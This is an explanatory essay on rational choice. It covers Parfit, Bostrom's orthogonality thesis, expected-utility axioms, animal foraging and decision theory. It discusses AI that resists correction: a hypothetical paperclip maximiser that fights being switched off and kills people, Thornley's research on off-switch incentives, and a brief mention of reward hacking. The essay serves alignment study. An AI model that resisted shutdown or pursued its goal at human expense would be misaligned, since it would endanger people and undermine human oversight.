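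To isolate the preference, the post offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. Before the Tuesday suffering, he would be brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he minds it fully. He has the strange preference Parfit described only if he picks Tuesday, because picking Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays.

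The choice removes the distractions but leaves only an intuition, which a follower of Hume can reject if he accepts that the man is unfortunate and very unlike us but has made no mistake. Parfit has to say that there are facts about what we have reason to want, and that someone can miss them while knowing every ordinary fact and never contradicting himself.

Philosophers disagree about more common preferences too. A child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting fifteen minutes for two shows what they call near-bias. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* treats the claim that near-bias is irrational as one that hardly needs defending. But it argues that future-bias, the equally familiar wish to have one's pains in the past instead of the future, cannot be judged rational or irrational.

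### The orthogonality thesis and the paperclip maximiser

Parfit's man could still be superb at getting what he wants. He might find a surgeon with a free Tuesday before anyone else does. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses him to make this point and takes no side on whether he is irrational. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence in this sense and an agent's final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake, can vary more or less independently. ("Orthogonal" describes axes at right angles, where a point can move along one without moving along the other.)

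The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It carries out whichever plan it predicts will produce the most paperclips. Its first steps might look sensible, such as earning money and buying a factory. The AI would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips. With enough power, it would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Onlookers would call this insane, although every step serves the goal.

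Bostrom's main argument is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. The same skill at prediction and planning is useful for making the most paperclips or saving the most lives. Hume's theory that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support this view, because knowledge alone could not then give an agent a goal. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a very intelligent agent might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or might never form those beliefs.

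He allows some exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if we take it literally. He defends a narrower version that excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that the agent would need, say, twenty years to check what they are.

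One of Armstrong's arguments uses an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if somebody did this or that. Connecting it to a simpler program that asks about each available action and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips would create a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to say that nobody could build the oracle, or that it would stop working when the questions were about paperclips. A critic might say nobody could build it because nothing could predict the whole world without having goals of its own. That could be true, but it is a large claim about prediction and needs its own defence.

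### Why would a clever AI want something so trivial?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could kill everyone, argue that an AI can be very capable and still pursue a goal that seems pointless to people. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online material for their book, they compare an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes to a person who drives very well but doesn't want to go anywhere that you would want to go. They are answering the many people who feel that such a clever machine would notice that paperclips are pointless.

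*Orthogonality*, another of their pieces, gives the argument behind the comparison. It describes a woman who has to sell titanium cubes to feed her family. She works out how to make them efficiently, and she won't stop out of boredom unless something else would pay as well. It then describes a mind with no family to feed, in which the same calculations control its actions directly. This mind is just as good at making cubes, and boredom won't stop it because boredom doesn't affect what it does. It could get top marks in an ethics exam and still continue making cubes.

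Yudkowsky and Soares use two imaginary birds to discuss whether an agent might spare a little for things outside its goal. The birds' species feels that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. One bird hopes that rich aliens would put the correct number of stones in their nests, since this would use almost none of their wealth. The other replies that the aliens don't care about it even slightly, so they have no reason to spend even a little on it.

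Yudkowsky and Soares also say that our sense that happiness is valuable in itself is only a fact about how humans see the world. Many philosophers would dispute this claim, but the argument about the cubes doesn't depend on it. Someone who believes happiness is objectively good and cubes are worthless can still agree that a machine could be designed to make cubes.

Even a goal that sounds worthwhile can lead to behaviour that looks pointless. *Taking the AI's Perspective* discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wanted superintelligent AIs to look for simple explanations of everything they observe. Science and art both involve simplicity, so he expected such AIs to value scientists and artists. In 2009 Yudkowsky objected that the AIs could achieve this goal much better without people, by building devices that turn a short "seed" number into masses of complicated data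 and then revealing the seed. Each time, the seed would provide a very short explanation for a baffling set of observations. A person would find this hollow, but it would serve the stated goal better than talking to scientists.

### What if some things really are worth wanting?

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. Those who reject Bostrom's thesis can argue from how much a superhuman reasoner would have to know. It would master mathematics and logic, whose truths nobody learns just by observing the world. It would also understand moral philosophy well enough to predict the behavior of people who care about it. If there are truths about what is worth wanting, it would be strange for this reasoner to miss only those.

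Realists can also point out that evolution shaped people to leave descendants, yet some people have reasoned their way to caring about strangers and animals. And being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but we wouldn't expect her to go on rejecting it after unlimited study.

Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that this hope needs three things to be true together:

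- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Suppose a philosopher is 60% confident of the first claim. She gives the second a 70% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if the first two are. Her confidence in the combination should be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%. So she can believe in moral realism and still doubt that it would stop the paperclip maximiser.

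Häggström also explains why the maximiser might understand the criticism and not change. If it considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its current standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch in unusual cases, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. Switching would then lead to more paperclips than refusing.

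Häggström admits that his argument is a little circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a stable final goal that governs even its reflection about goals. People who think that moral knowledge motivates any sufficiently intelligent agent deny this. His argument shows how an agent of the kind he describes would reason, but not whether every very intelligent agent could be of that kind.

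Some realists may agree with Bostrom. Parfit's man doesn't contradict himself, so thinking longer and more carefully may never change his mind. If careful thinking isn't enough to recognize truths about value, then recognizing them takes something besides intelligence, and a machine might lack it.

Even an AI that found the true morality and followed it might horrify us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* where pleasure turns out to be the only good. An AI that acted on this truth would have strong reason to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement of matter for this purpose, so it would kill us all. People would probably call this AI mad too, although on that theory neither its goal nor its planning is mistaken.

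### Does being an agent rule out some goals?

Followers of Immanuel Kant argue that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to certain limits on their goals. They try to use these limits to criticise goals without relying on moral facts that an agent might overlook. Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hold that moral requirements come from what it takes to be a rational agent, so an agent can't reject them without undermining its own reasons.

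Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) has an unusually explicit argument of this type. Armstrong mentions that it has inspired at least one researcher's work on the morality of AI. In outline it goes:

1. An agent that acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. It needs freedom and some basic well-being to pursue any purpose, so it must regard these as necessary goods.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them, meaning that others ought not to take them away.
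4. Its ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents have the same ground, so it has to grant them the same right.

If this argument works, a paperclip maximiser that kills people contradicts itself. The third step is doubtful, though. A chess player needs to keep her king safe, but she doesn't think her opponent does anything wrong by attacking it. The paperclip maximiser could likewise guard its freedom without claiming that others ought to respect it.

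A Kantian can answer that something which makes no such claims isn't really an agent. The philosopher David Enoch's well-known objection to replies like this is that the thing could be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aims are supposed to be essential to agency. The Kantian hasn't yet given it a reason to want to be an agent, and it can still make paperclips whatever we call it. The Kantian argument works only if every capable planner is committed to claims about rights, so one possible design that isn't would be enough for Bostrom.

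### Do arguments about AI risk use two meanings of "intelligence"?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) criticise a common argument that relies on Bostrom's thesis. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI might end humanity. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about an AI with general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second holds for instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by the word.

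Müller and Cannon try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, the AI should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, because people can. If it means instrumental intelligence, AlphaGo already has a great deal of it and threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. A dangerous version would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why such an AI couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They write that the line between what it could and couldn't realise "seems to be arbitrary."

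Häggström answers that an agent can consider a thought without accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would be intelligent enough to conclude that it isn't. It could also consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility" if everything else stays the same. If utility means games won, the statement is false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the AI may well agree and then carry on, because that isn't its goal.

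Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle. But their general gives up the battle to win the war, which was already her goal. A better example for them would be a general who gave up on the war itself, for a reason that didn't come from anything else she wanted. People sometimes seem to change their deepest goals, but they also have many conflicting goals and are often unsure what they want, so it is hard to find a clear case where no other desire caused the change.

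An AI with a jumble of goals like people's might revise them much as people do. Müller and Cannon's criticism is therefore a good objection to imagining superintelligence as a far cleverer human and then assuming it has one fixed goal. They still expect that a system with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Possible goals and likely goals

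None of these arguments shows how likely a paperclip maximiser is. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* limits the thesis to which designs are possible, and doesn't predict what researchers would want to build. Bostrom adds in a note that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligence the goal you choose.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that a highly intelligent AI won't necessarily be friendly, then talk as if an unfriendly one were likely or even certain. The post attributes this partly to misleading language in the papers that introduced the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's paper does say that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That may be true if programmers write the goal in by hand, but it is less obvious for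 systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to acquire bad goals, but they recognise this needs a separate argument. Any way of producing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network to improve its score, and they think it favours complex, weird and unintended preferences. We can test this only by studying how training shapes real systems, not by answering Hume or Parfit. Relevant cases include reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

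Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, imagines an AI's goal as a point that can move as the AI reflects and changes. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, but it always ends up in the same place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. There could also be a limited number of resting places, each attracting goals that start near it. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and would need to make sure the AI's goal started near a good resting place.

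## Can an agent do best while breaking the rules of consistent choice?

Someone who accepts an agent's goal may still object that its choices are inconsistent. For example, a person who picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea seems confused about what she wants. Economists have rules for consistent choice that they apply to any goal, from saving lives to making paperclips. Some animals and people seem to do better by breaking these rules, even though the rules look hard to argue with.

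### The axioms of expected utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard rules for preferences between lotteries in the 1940s. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it likes X more. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
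- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. So no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- **Independence:** X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides changes nothing.

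Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. The utility function is just a compact description of what the agent prefers, so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything.

Under a fifth rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an agent that picks X from a menu of X and Y should not switch to Y when the menu also includes Z, though it may switch to Z. A diner breaks this rule if she orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when she hears that there is also cherry.

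### How to lose €10 on hot drinks

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the woman in the first example starts with a cup of tea and €10, and a trader offers her swaps at 10 cents each. She prefers water to tea, so she pays to swap her tea for water. She prefers coffee to water, so she pays again, and she prefers tea to coffee, so she pays a third time. She now has the tea she started with and €9.70. After 33 rounds she has 10 cents left, and one more swap leaves her with a glass of water and no money.

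She wanted each swap when she made it. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence.

The money pump works only on someone who considers each offer separately. If she foresees the whole series, she can compare "tea and €10" with "tea and €9.70" and refuse the first swap. So the example shows that something is wrong with acting on such preferences one at a time, but not that everyone who has them will end up poor.

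### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent just by looking at them. In his best-known example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the bowl had held two apples, he would have taken one. The second apple ought to be irrelevant, since he leaves it in the bowl, but it reverses his choice.

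*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) discusses another of Sen's examples. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. He then mentions that you could also have cocaine, and you decide to stay at home. You have learned something about your host from the longer menu that makes tea at his house less attractive.

The second apple matters because it changes what the guest would be doing if he took one, even though he learns nothing new about the fruit or his host. Neither person seems irrational, so the rule about irrelevant alternatives can't apply to options described only as "tea" or "apple".

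### An animal whose food choices go in a circle

Manners play no part in models of animals that gather food as fast as they can, and these animals can break the rules too. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed this for transitivity as well as irrelevant alternatives. Huneman and Martens give a simplified version with three foods:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Energy per unit of time |
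|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

The animal eats one item at a time. Foods A and C vanish after one unit of time, whether or not the animal picks them. Food B stays available if it is there at the start, and a food that is missing at the start never turns up. The animal does best by getting as much energy as it can over the next 20 units of time:

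- **A or B:** A brings 20. Eating B four times brings 32, so the animal should choose B.
- **B or C:** B four times brings 32. C followed by B twice brings 18 + 16 = 34, so it should choose C.
- **A or C:** A brings 20. C brings 18 and then there is nothing left to eat, so it should choose A.

The animal takes B over A, C over B, and A over C, which violates transitivity. When all three foods are available, its best plan is again to take C and then B twice. Adding B therefore switches its first choice from A to C, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An animal with a fixed ranking of the three foods would choose wrongly in at least one pair and lose at least 2 units of energy.

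No trader could exploit this animal through a cycle of trades. Suppose it has C with B to follow, which is worth 34. To keep the cycle going, the trader must get the animal to swap this for A, which is worth 20, and it will refuse. It prefers A to C only when there is no B to follow, and then C is worth just 18. The animal wants energy, and it consistently prefers 34 to 32, 32 to 20, and 20 to 18.

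The same reasoning applies to some human choices. *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a University of Bristol paper, describes a small-scale property developer who renovates one house at a time. Because some houses take longer to renovate than others, a third house on the market can change which of the other two is better to buy first.

An earlier model, in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007), produces intransitive choices because an option can affect a decision without being chosen, by protecting the animal against a run of bad luck. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues) explains how. A foraging animal can starve or be eaten, and places with more food may also have more predators. Suppose the safest place doesn't quite provide enough to live on.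 If a rich but dangerous place is nearby, the animal can stay safe while its reserves last and go there in an emergency. Without that fallback, it may have to move early to a place with moderate risk. Its choice between the safe place and the moderate one therefore depends on whether the dangerous place is available, even while it isn't using it.

In both models, the options available now help predict which options will be available later. If B also vanished after one unit of time, A would yield 20, C 18 and B 8, and there would be no cycle.

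### What real animals do

Biologists have seen hummingbirds, honeybees and grey jays break the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Rufous hummingbirds choosing between two kinds of flower prefer the one whose nectar varies less, but when there are three kinds they prefer the one with intermediate variation. Nobody has shown that this switch helps them. In a typical experiment the current options don't predict the later ones, but Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals may respond as if they do. The bird would then be making a real mistake in the laboratory by following a rule that works well in the wild.

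Sometimes an animal's choices look inconsistent because the experimenter has overlooked a change in the animal. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments in which adding a poor third option changed starlings' choice between the other two. The effect appeared only when the set-up also changed the birds' state, for example by making them hungrier, and a hungrier bird can reasonably choose differently.

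Other violations may have no benefit. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that tiny worms preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. It traces this circle to the way single sensory neurons respond. Worms with these neurons may do well in the soil, but that would need separate evidence. Fawcett and colleagues warn that one plausible evolutionary explanation doesn't rule out others, and they want evolutionary models to predict which animals will show a bias and when.

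### When a whole population takes the same gamble

In an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, the odds an animal faces aren't enough to determine what it should do. In terms of offspring, suppose cautious animals always have 5, while gamblers have either 9 or 1 with equal chances. Both types average 5, so if each gambler's luck is independent, a large group of gamblers grows fivefold every generation, just like the cautious type.

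Now suppose the outcome depends on the weather, so that all the gamblers have a good year or a bad year together. Over one good year and one bad year, their numbers multiply by 9 × 1 = 9. The cautious animals multiply by 5 × 5 = 25 in the same time, so they will eventually make up nearly the whole population. Gambling is now much worse, even though each gambler faces the same odds as before.

If all the risk is shared, we can restore expected utility by defining utility as the logarithm of the number of offspring, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the numbers. This doesn't work when some of the risk is shared and some is separate. Huneman and Martens reply that an individual animal in that situation probably isn't maximising its fitness anyway, since it would have to adjust its behaviour to how common gambling is in the whole population. That removes the conflict, but it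 means accepting that natural selection doesn't always produce individuals that maximise anything.

### Shortcuts when thinking costs something

None of these animals spends time or effort working out what to do. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths include that time and effort in the problem, using resource-rational analysis.

Lieder and Griffiths have applied this idea to anchoring. When people estimate a number, they often start from one that comes to mind and adjust it, usually not far enough. Suppose a builder needs to order tiles for a floor that takes exactly 1,000, and every tile too many or too few costs him €1. His last job took 960, so he starts there. Each round of thought halves the remaining error and takes time worth €4:

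1. The first round cuts the error from 40 to 20, which saves €20.
2. The second cuts it from 20 to 10, which saves €10.
3. The third cuts it from 10 to 5, which saves €5.
4. A fourth would cut it from 5 to 2.5, which would save only €2.50, so he stops.

He orders 995 tiles. Thinking costs him €12 and the error €5, a total of €17, while measuring the floor exactly would have taken €30 worth of time. Another builder, whose last job took 1,040 tiles, would order 1,005 for the same floor. The two builders give different answers to the same question because of an irrelevant number, the tile count from their last job, yet both do better than they would have by measuring. If measuring cost less than €17, both would do better to measure.

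A clever builder might notice that he always stops short, and add 5 tiles at the end. So the shortcut is best only among the procedures he can run, as with bounded optimality.

Limited calculation can also make a third option relevant. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* argues that this happens when people can judge the value of options only roughly. Suppose you are choosing between two flats and can't tell which is better, so you expect each to be better than half the flats in town. You then see a third, picked at random, which is clearly worse than the first but hard to compare with the second. You should now expect the first to be better than about two-thirds of the flats in town. This gives you a reason to choose it over the second, though you would never take the third. The reasoning fails if an estate agent picked the third flat to make the first look good.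 Unlike the foraging model, this explanation doesn't depend on any option disappearing later.

### Does redescribing the options save the rules?

Many economists would say that no agent in the good cases has broken a rule. Herbert Gintis told Nature News in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that the foraging result was unsurprising, because the animal really has more than three options. Huneman and Martens agree. The animal's preferences are over outcomes such as "C and then nothing" and "C and then B twice", and those preferences satisfy every rule. Likewise, the dinner guest distinguishes "taking the last apple" from "taking an apple and leaving one".

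Fawcett and colleagues make the related point that the axioms concern one-off choices, while an animal makes a long sequence of choices. But a one-off choice can be between whole policies, and an animal that follows the policy that yields the most energy is consistent in its choice of policy.

This is convincing for the foraging animal, but the same reasoning would excuse anyone. The woman with the drinks could say that "tea when I could have had water" and "tea when I could have had coffee" are different outcomes. Her preferences would then no longer form a circle, but she has still lost €10. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) recognise in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that if choices are rational whenever they maximise some utility, very bizarre choices can be rational. With no limit on redescription, nobody could break the rules, so following them would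 be no achievement.

The philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to care about being greedy, so the guest's distinction is allowed. It is harder to see why tea should be worse just because water was available. Broome's proposal requires us to decide which preferences are reasonable, and a follower of Hume says that we can't use reason to decide this. On Broome's view, we can't check whether an agent is consistent without some judgement about what is worth caring about.

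Someone who wants to avoid that judgement can test the new description on new choices. If the guest really minds taking the last apple, he should take it after the host says there are more in the kitchen. If the foraging animal plans to eat B later, its preference for C over A should vanish once it learns that B won't last. Tanya Latty, who has studied similar choices in slime moulds, suggested to Nature News that researchers could train animals on foods that disappear and reappear at different rates. The woman with the drinks would also have to predict her swaps before making them, and a description that fits only her past swaps would fail.

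### Does a capable AI have to obey the axioms?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used money pumps to argue that a very capable AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser. He argues that agents whose preferences don't fit a utility function can be led into dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. For example, paying €10 to end up with water is dominated by paying 10 cents for the same water. A highly capable agent wouldn't keep wasting what it wants in this way, he reasons, so its behaviour should fit a utility function.

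Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this conclusion predicts very little. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the robot makes exactly those twitches, and 0 to every other history, the robot perfectly maximises expected utility. We can construct a utility function this way for any behaviour, including handing a trader €10 in a hundred instalments. So we can't predict whether an AI will seek power, make paperclips or twitch just from knowing that it will maximise some utility function.

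The conclusion rules out more behavior if utility can depend only on certain things. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a small world where each action leads to a definite next state, and the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. Suppose an agent can end up with either a cube or a sphere from each of two rooms, and it goes for the cube in one room and the sphere in the other. If it strictly prefers one of these final states to the other, one of its choices is a mistake. But to call it a mistake, we need evidence that the agent cares only about the final state. Sen's guest cares about how he got his apple, and would look inconsistent to anyone who considered only what he ended up with.

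Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step. People cite several theorems for the claim that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility, and he argues that none of them states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four axioms with expected utility, but it is not about losing money. A critic objected in the paper's discussion that one could equally deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, since those also rest on assumptions that somebody could reject. All theorems have assumptions, but here one of them, completeness, is also one of the things the argument is supposed to establish.

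In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that the argument fails. It has at least one practical gap. An AI that would lose everything to a certain kind of trader loses nothing if it never meets one, and training doesn't select against a weakness that never affects the score. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where exploitation is common and the agent loses something it clearly wants. For example, a program that traded shares the way the woman swaps drinks would soon run out of money.

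### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Suppose a graduate can work as a lawyer in Lisbon for €50,000 a year or as a violinist in Oslo, and prefers neither job to the other. If she were exactly indifferent, another €1,000 for the Lisbon job would make her prefer it. But she still prefers neither job after the raise, although she would rather have the extra money if she went to Lisbon. Her preferences have a gap, so they violate completeness.

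A trader might exploit this gap. She starts with the Lisbon job, and he offers her the Oslo job instead. She accepts because she has no preference between the two. He then offers her Lisbon at €49,000, and she accepts for the same reason. She is back in her original job, earning €1,000 a year less. Yudkowsky gave Thornley this kind of answer, saying that he would swap such an agent's goods in whichever direction suited him and didn't expect it to object.

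Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The graduate gave up Lisbon at €50,000, so she refuses it at €49,000 and stays in Oslo, which is no worse than the job she started with. A simpler rule, trading only for something strictly better, would also stop this trader, but it can make her miss a good deal. She would refuse Oslo even if accepting it would have led to an offer of Lisbon at €51,000. If she knows about both offers in advance, she can avoid missing the deal by comparing whole plans, since Lisbon at €51,000 is better than Lisbon at €50,000.

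Under Thornley's rule, two people with the same preferences and current offers may choose differently because of what they turned down in the past. Defenders of completeness find that irrational because they think only what can still happen should count. But the rule protects the graduate's salary and only requires her to remember one job offer.

Thornley thinks that such gaps could help make AI safe. Researchers have long wanted an AI that pursues a goal competently and still lets people switch it off. He argues that a useful agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and unaffected by the menu will often care whether somebody presses the off switch, and so have a reason to interfere. An AI with no preference between being switched off sooner and later would lack that reason. It isn't clear whether anyone can train an AI to have such a gap and keep it. The protective rule may also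 be a problem, because each refusal partly closes a gap in practice. After giving up Lisbon at €50,000, the graduate acts as if she prefers Oslo to Lisbon at €49,000. An AI that makes thousands of choices under this rule might come to act as if it had a preference about the off switch.

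## Can it pay to be an agent that acts against its own interest?

The hot-drinks trader made his €10 because he knew which swap his customer would accept next. When others can predict an agent, they can respond to what it would do as well as to what it does. A policy can then help an agent even though some of the acts it requires would leave the agent worse off.

### Threats and rational irrationality

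The economist Thomas Schelling studied such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a customer owes a shopkeeper €100, and suing her would cost him €500. If she knows that he would never sue at a loss, she can ignore his threat. But if she knows he is so hot-tempered that he would sue anyway, she will pay, and he won't need to sue. His temper gains him €100 as long as no customer refuses to pay and provokes him into suing.

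Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a more violent case, "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes, but the police need fifteen minutes to arrive. If the man opens the safe, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious.

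The man remembers reading Schelling and swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. No threat can now make him open the safe, and he is less likely to note the robber's license plate number, so the robber's best choice is to run.

Parfit thinks taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory. The man still acts irrationally afterwards and might hurt himself or his children, but this risk is smaller than the one he escaped. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

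An agent can also benefit from acting against its own interest when it has no opponent. Parfit describes Kate, a writer who believes that how well her life goes depends only on her own happiness. Her strongest desire is to write good books, and it sometimes drives her to work until she collapses. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared less about the books, and then the work would bore her. She is therefore happier overall with the desire, even though it leads to the collapses.

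### Parfit's hitchhiker

In another of Parfit's cases, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver would take him home for a reward, which he can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert.

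Parfit argues that the man can't simply decide to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do something that he knows he won't do. The man would have to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is against his interest.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, raise the stakes. The man is now dying, which is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he would really pay:

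- A man who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average.
- A man who wouldn't pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.

The man who would pay does far better. But once he is at the cash machine, he gets nothing for his $1,000 if he will never meet the driver again and nobody else will hear of it.

Whether it pays to be such an agent depends on how well other people can tell what the agent intends. Parfit points out that someone who can fool others may do best by appearing trustworthy and breaking promises in secret.

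### If the disposition is rational, is the act rational too?

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition that is good to have. On this view, the man is right to pay the driver.

Parfit replies with an example of two men on a desert island. One has a bomb that would kill them both, and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He uses this to force the other to work as his slave. The slave escapes by visibly turning himself into someone who ignores all threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Later the bomber forgets this change and threatens to blow up the island unless the other man hands over a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die.

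Parfit says it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one. He returned to the case in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001), written for a volume of essays on Gauthier. The benefits of believing that one should ignore threats don't show that one should, because a useful belief can still be false.

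### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent sees a transparent box, A, containing $1,000, and an opaque box, B, and may take both or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both.

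Nozick saw two arguments that both seem valid, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains. One uses the predictor's record:

- **Only B:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.
- **Both boxes:** 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 on average.

The other argument starts from the fact that the money either is already in B or isn't. If *q* is the probability that it is there, taking only B is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Nothing the agent does now can change *q*, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

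By the first calculation, taking only B is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the puzzle arises even if the predictor is often wrong.

### What three decision theories hold fixed

Under all three main theories in this debate, an agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ over what she should imagine changing when she considers each option.

| Theory | What changes with the choice | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem |
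|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Everything the choice is evidence about | Only what the agent already knows | Take only B |
| Causal | Whatever the act would cause | Everything else, including the prediction | Take both |
| Functional | Whatever depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, including good predictions of it | Everything else, including mere correlations | Take only B |

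Functional decision theory relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence", which holds between two things that compute the same function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 76 for 34 + 42, though neither causes the other to show it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator, so the agent should treat her decision as settling both what she does and what the predictor expected.

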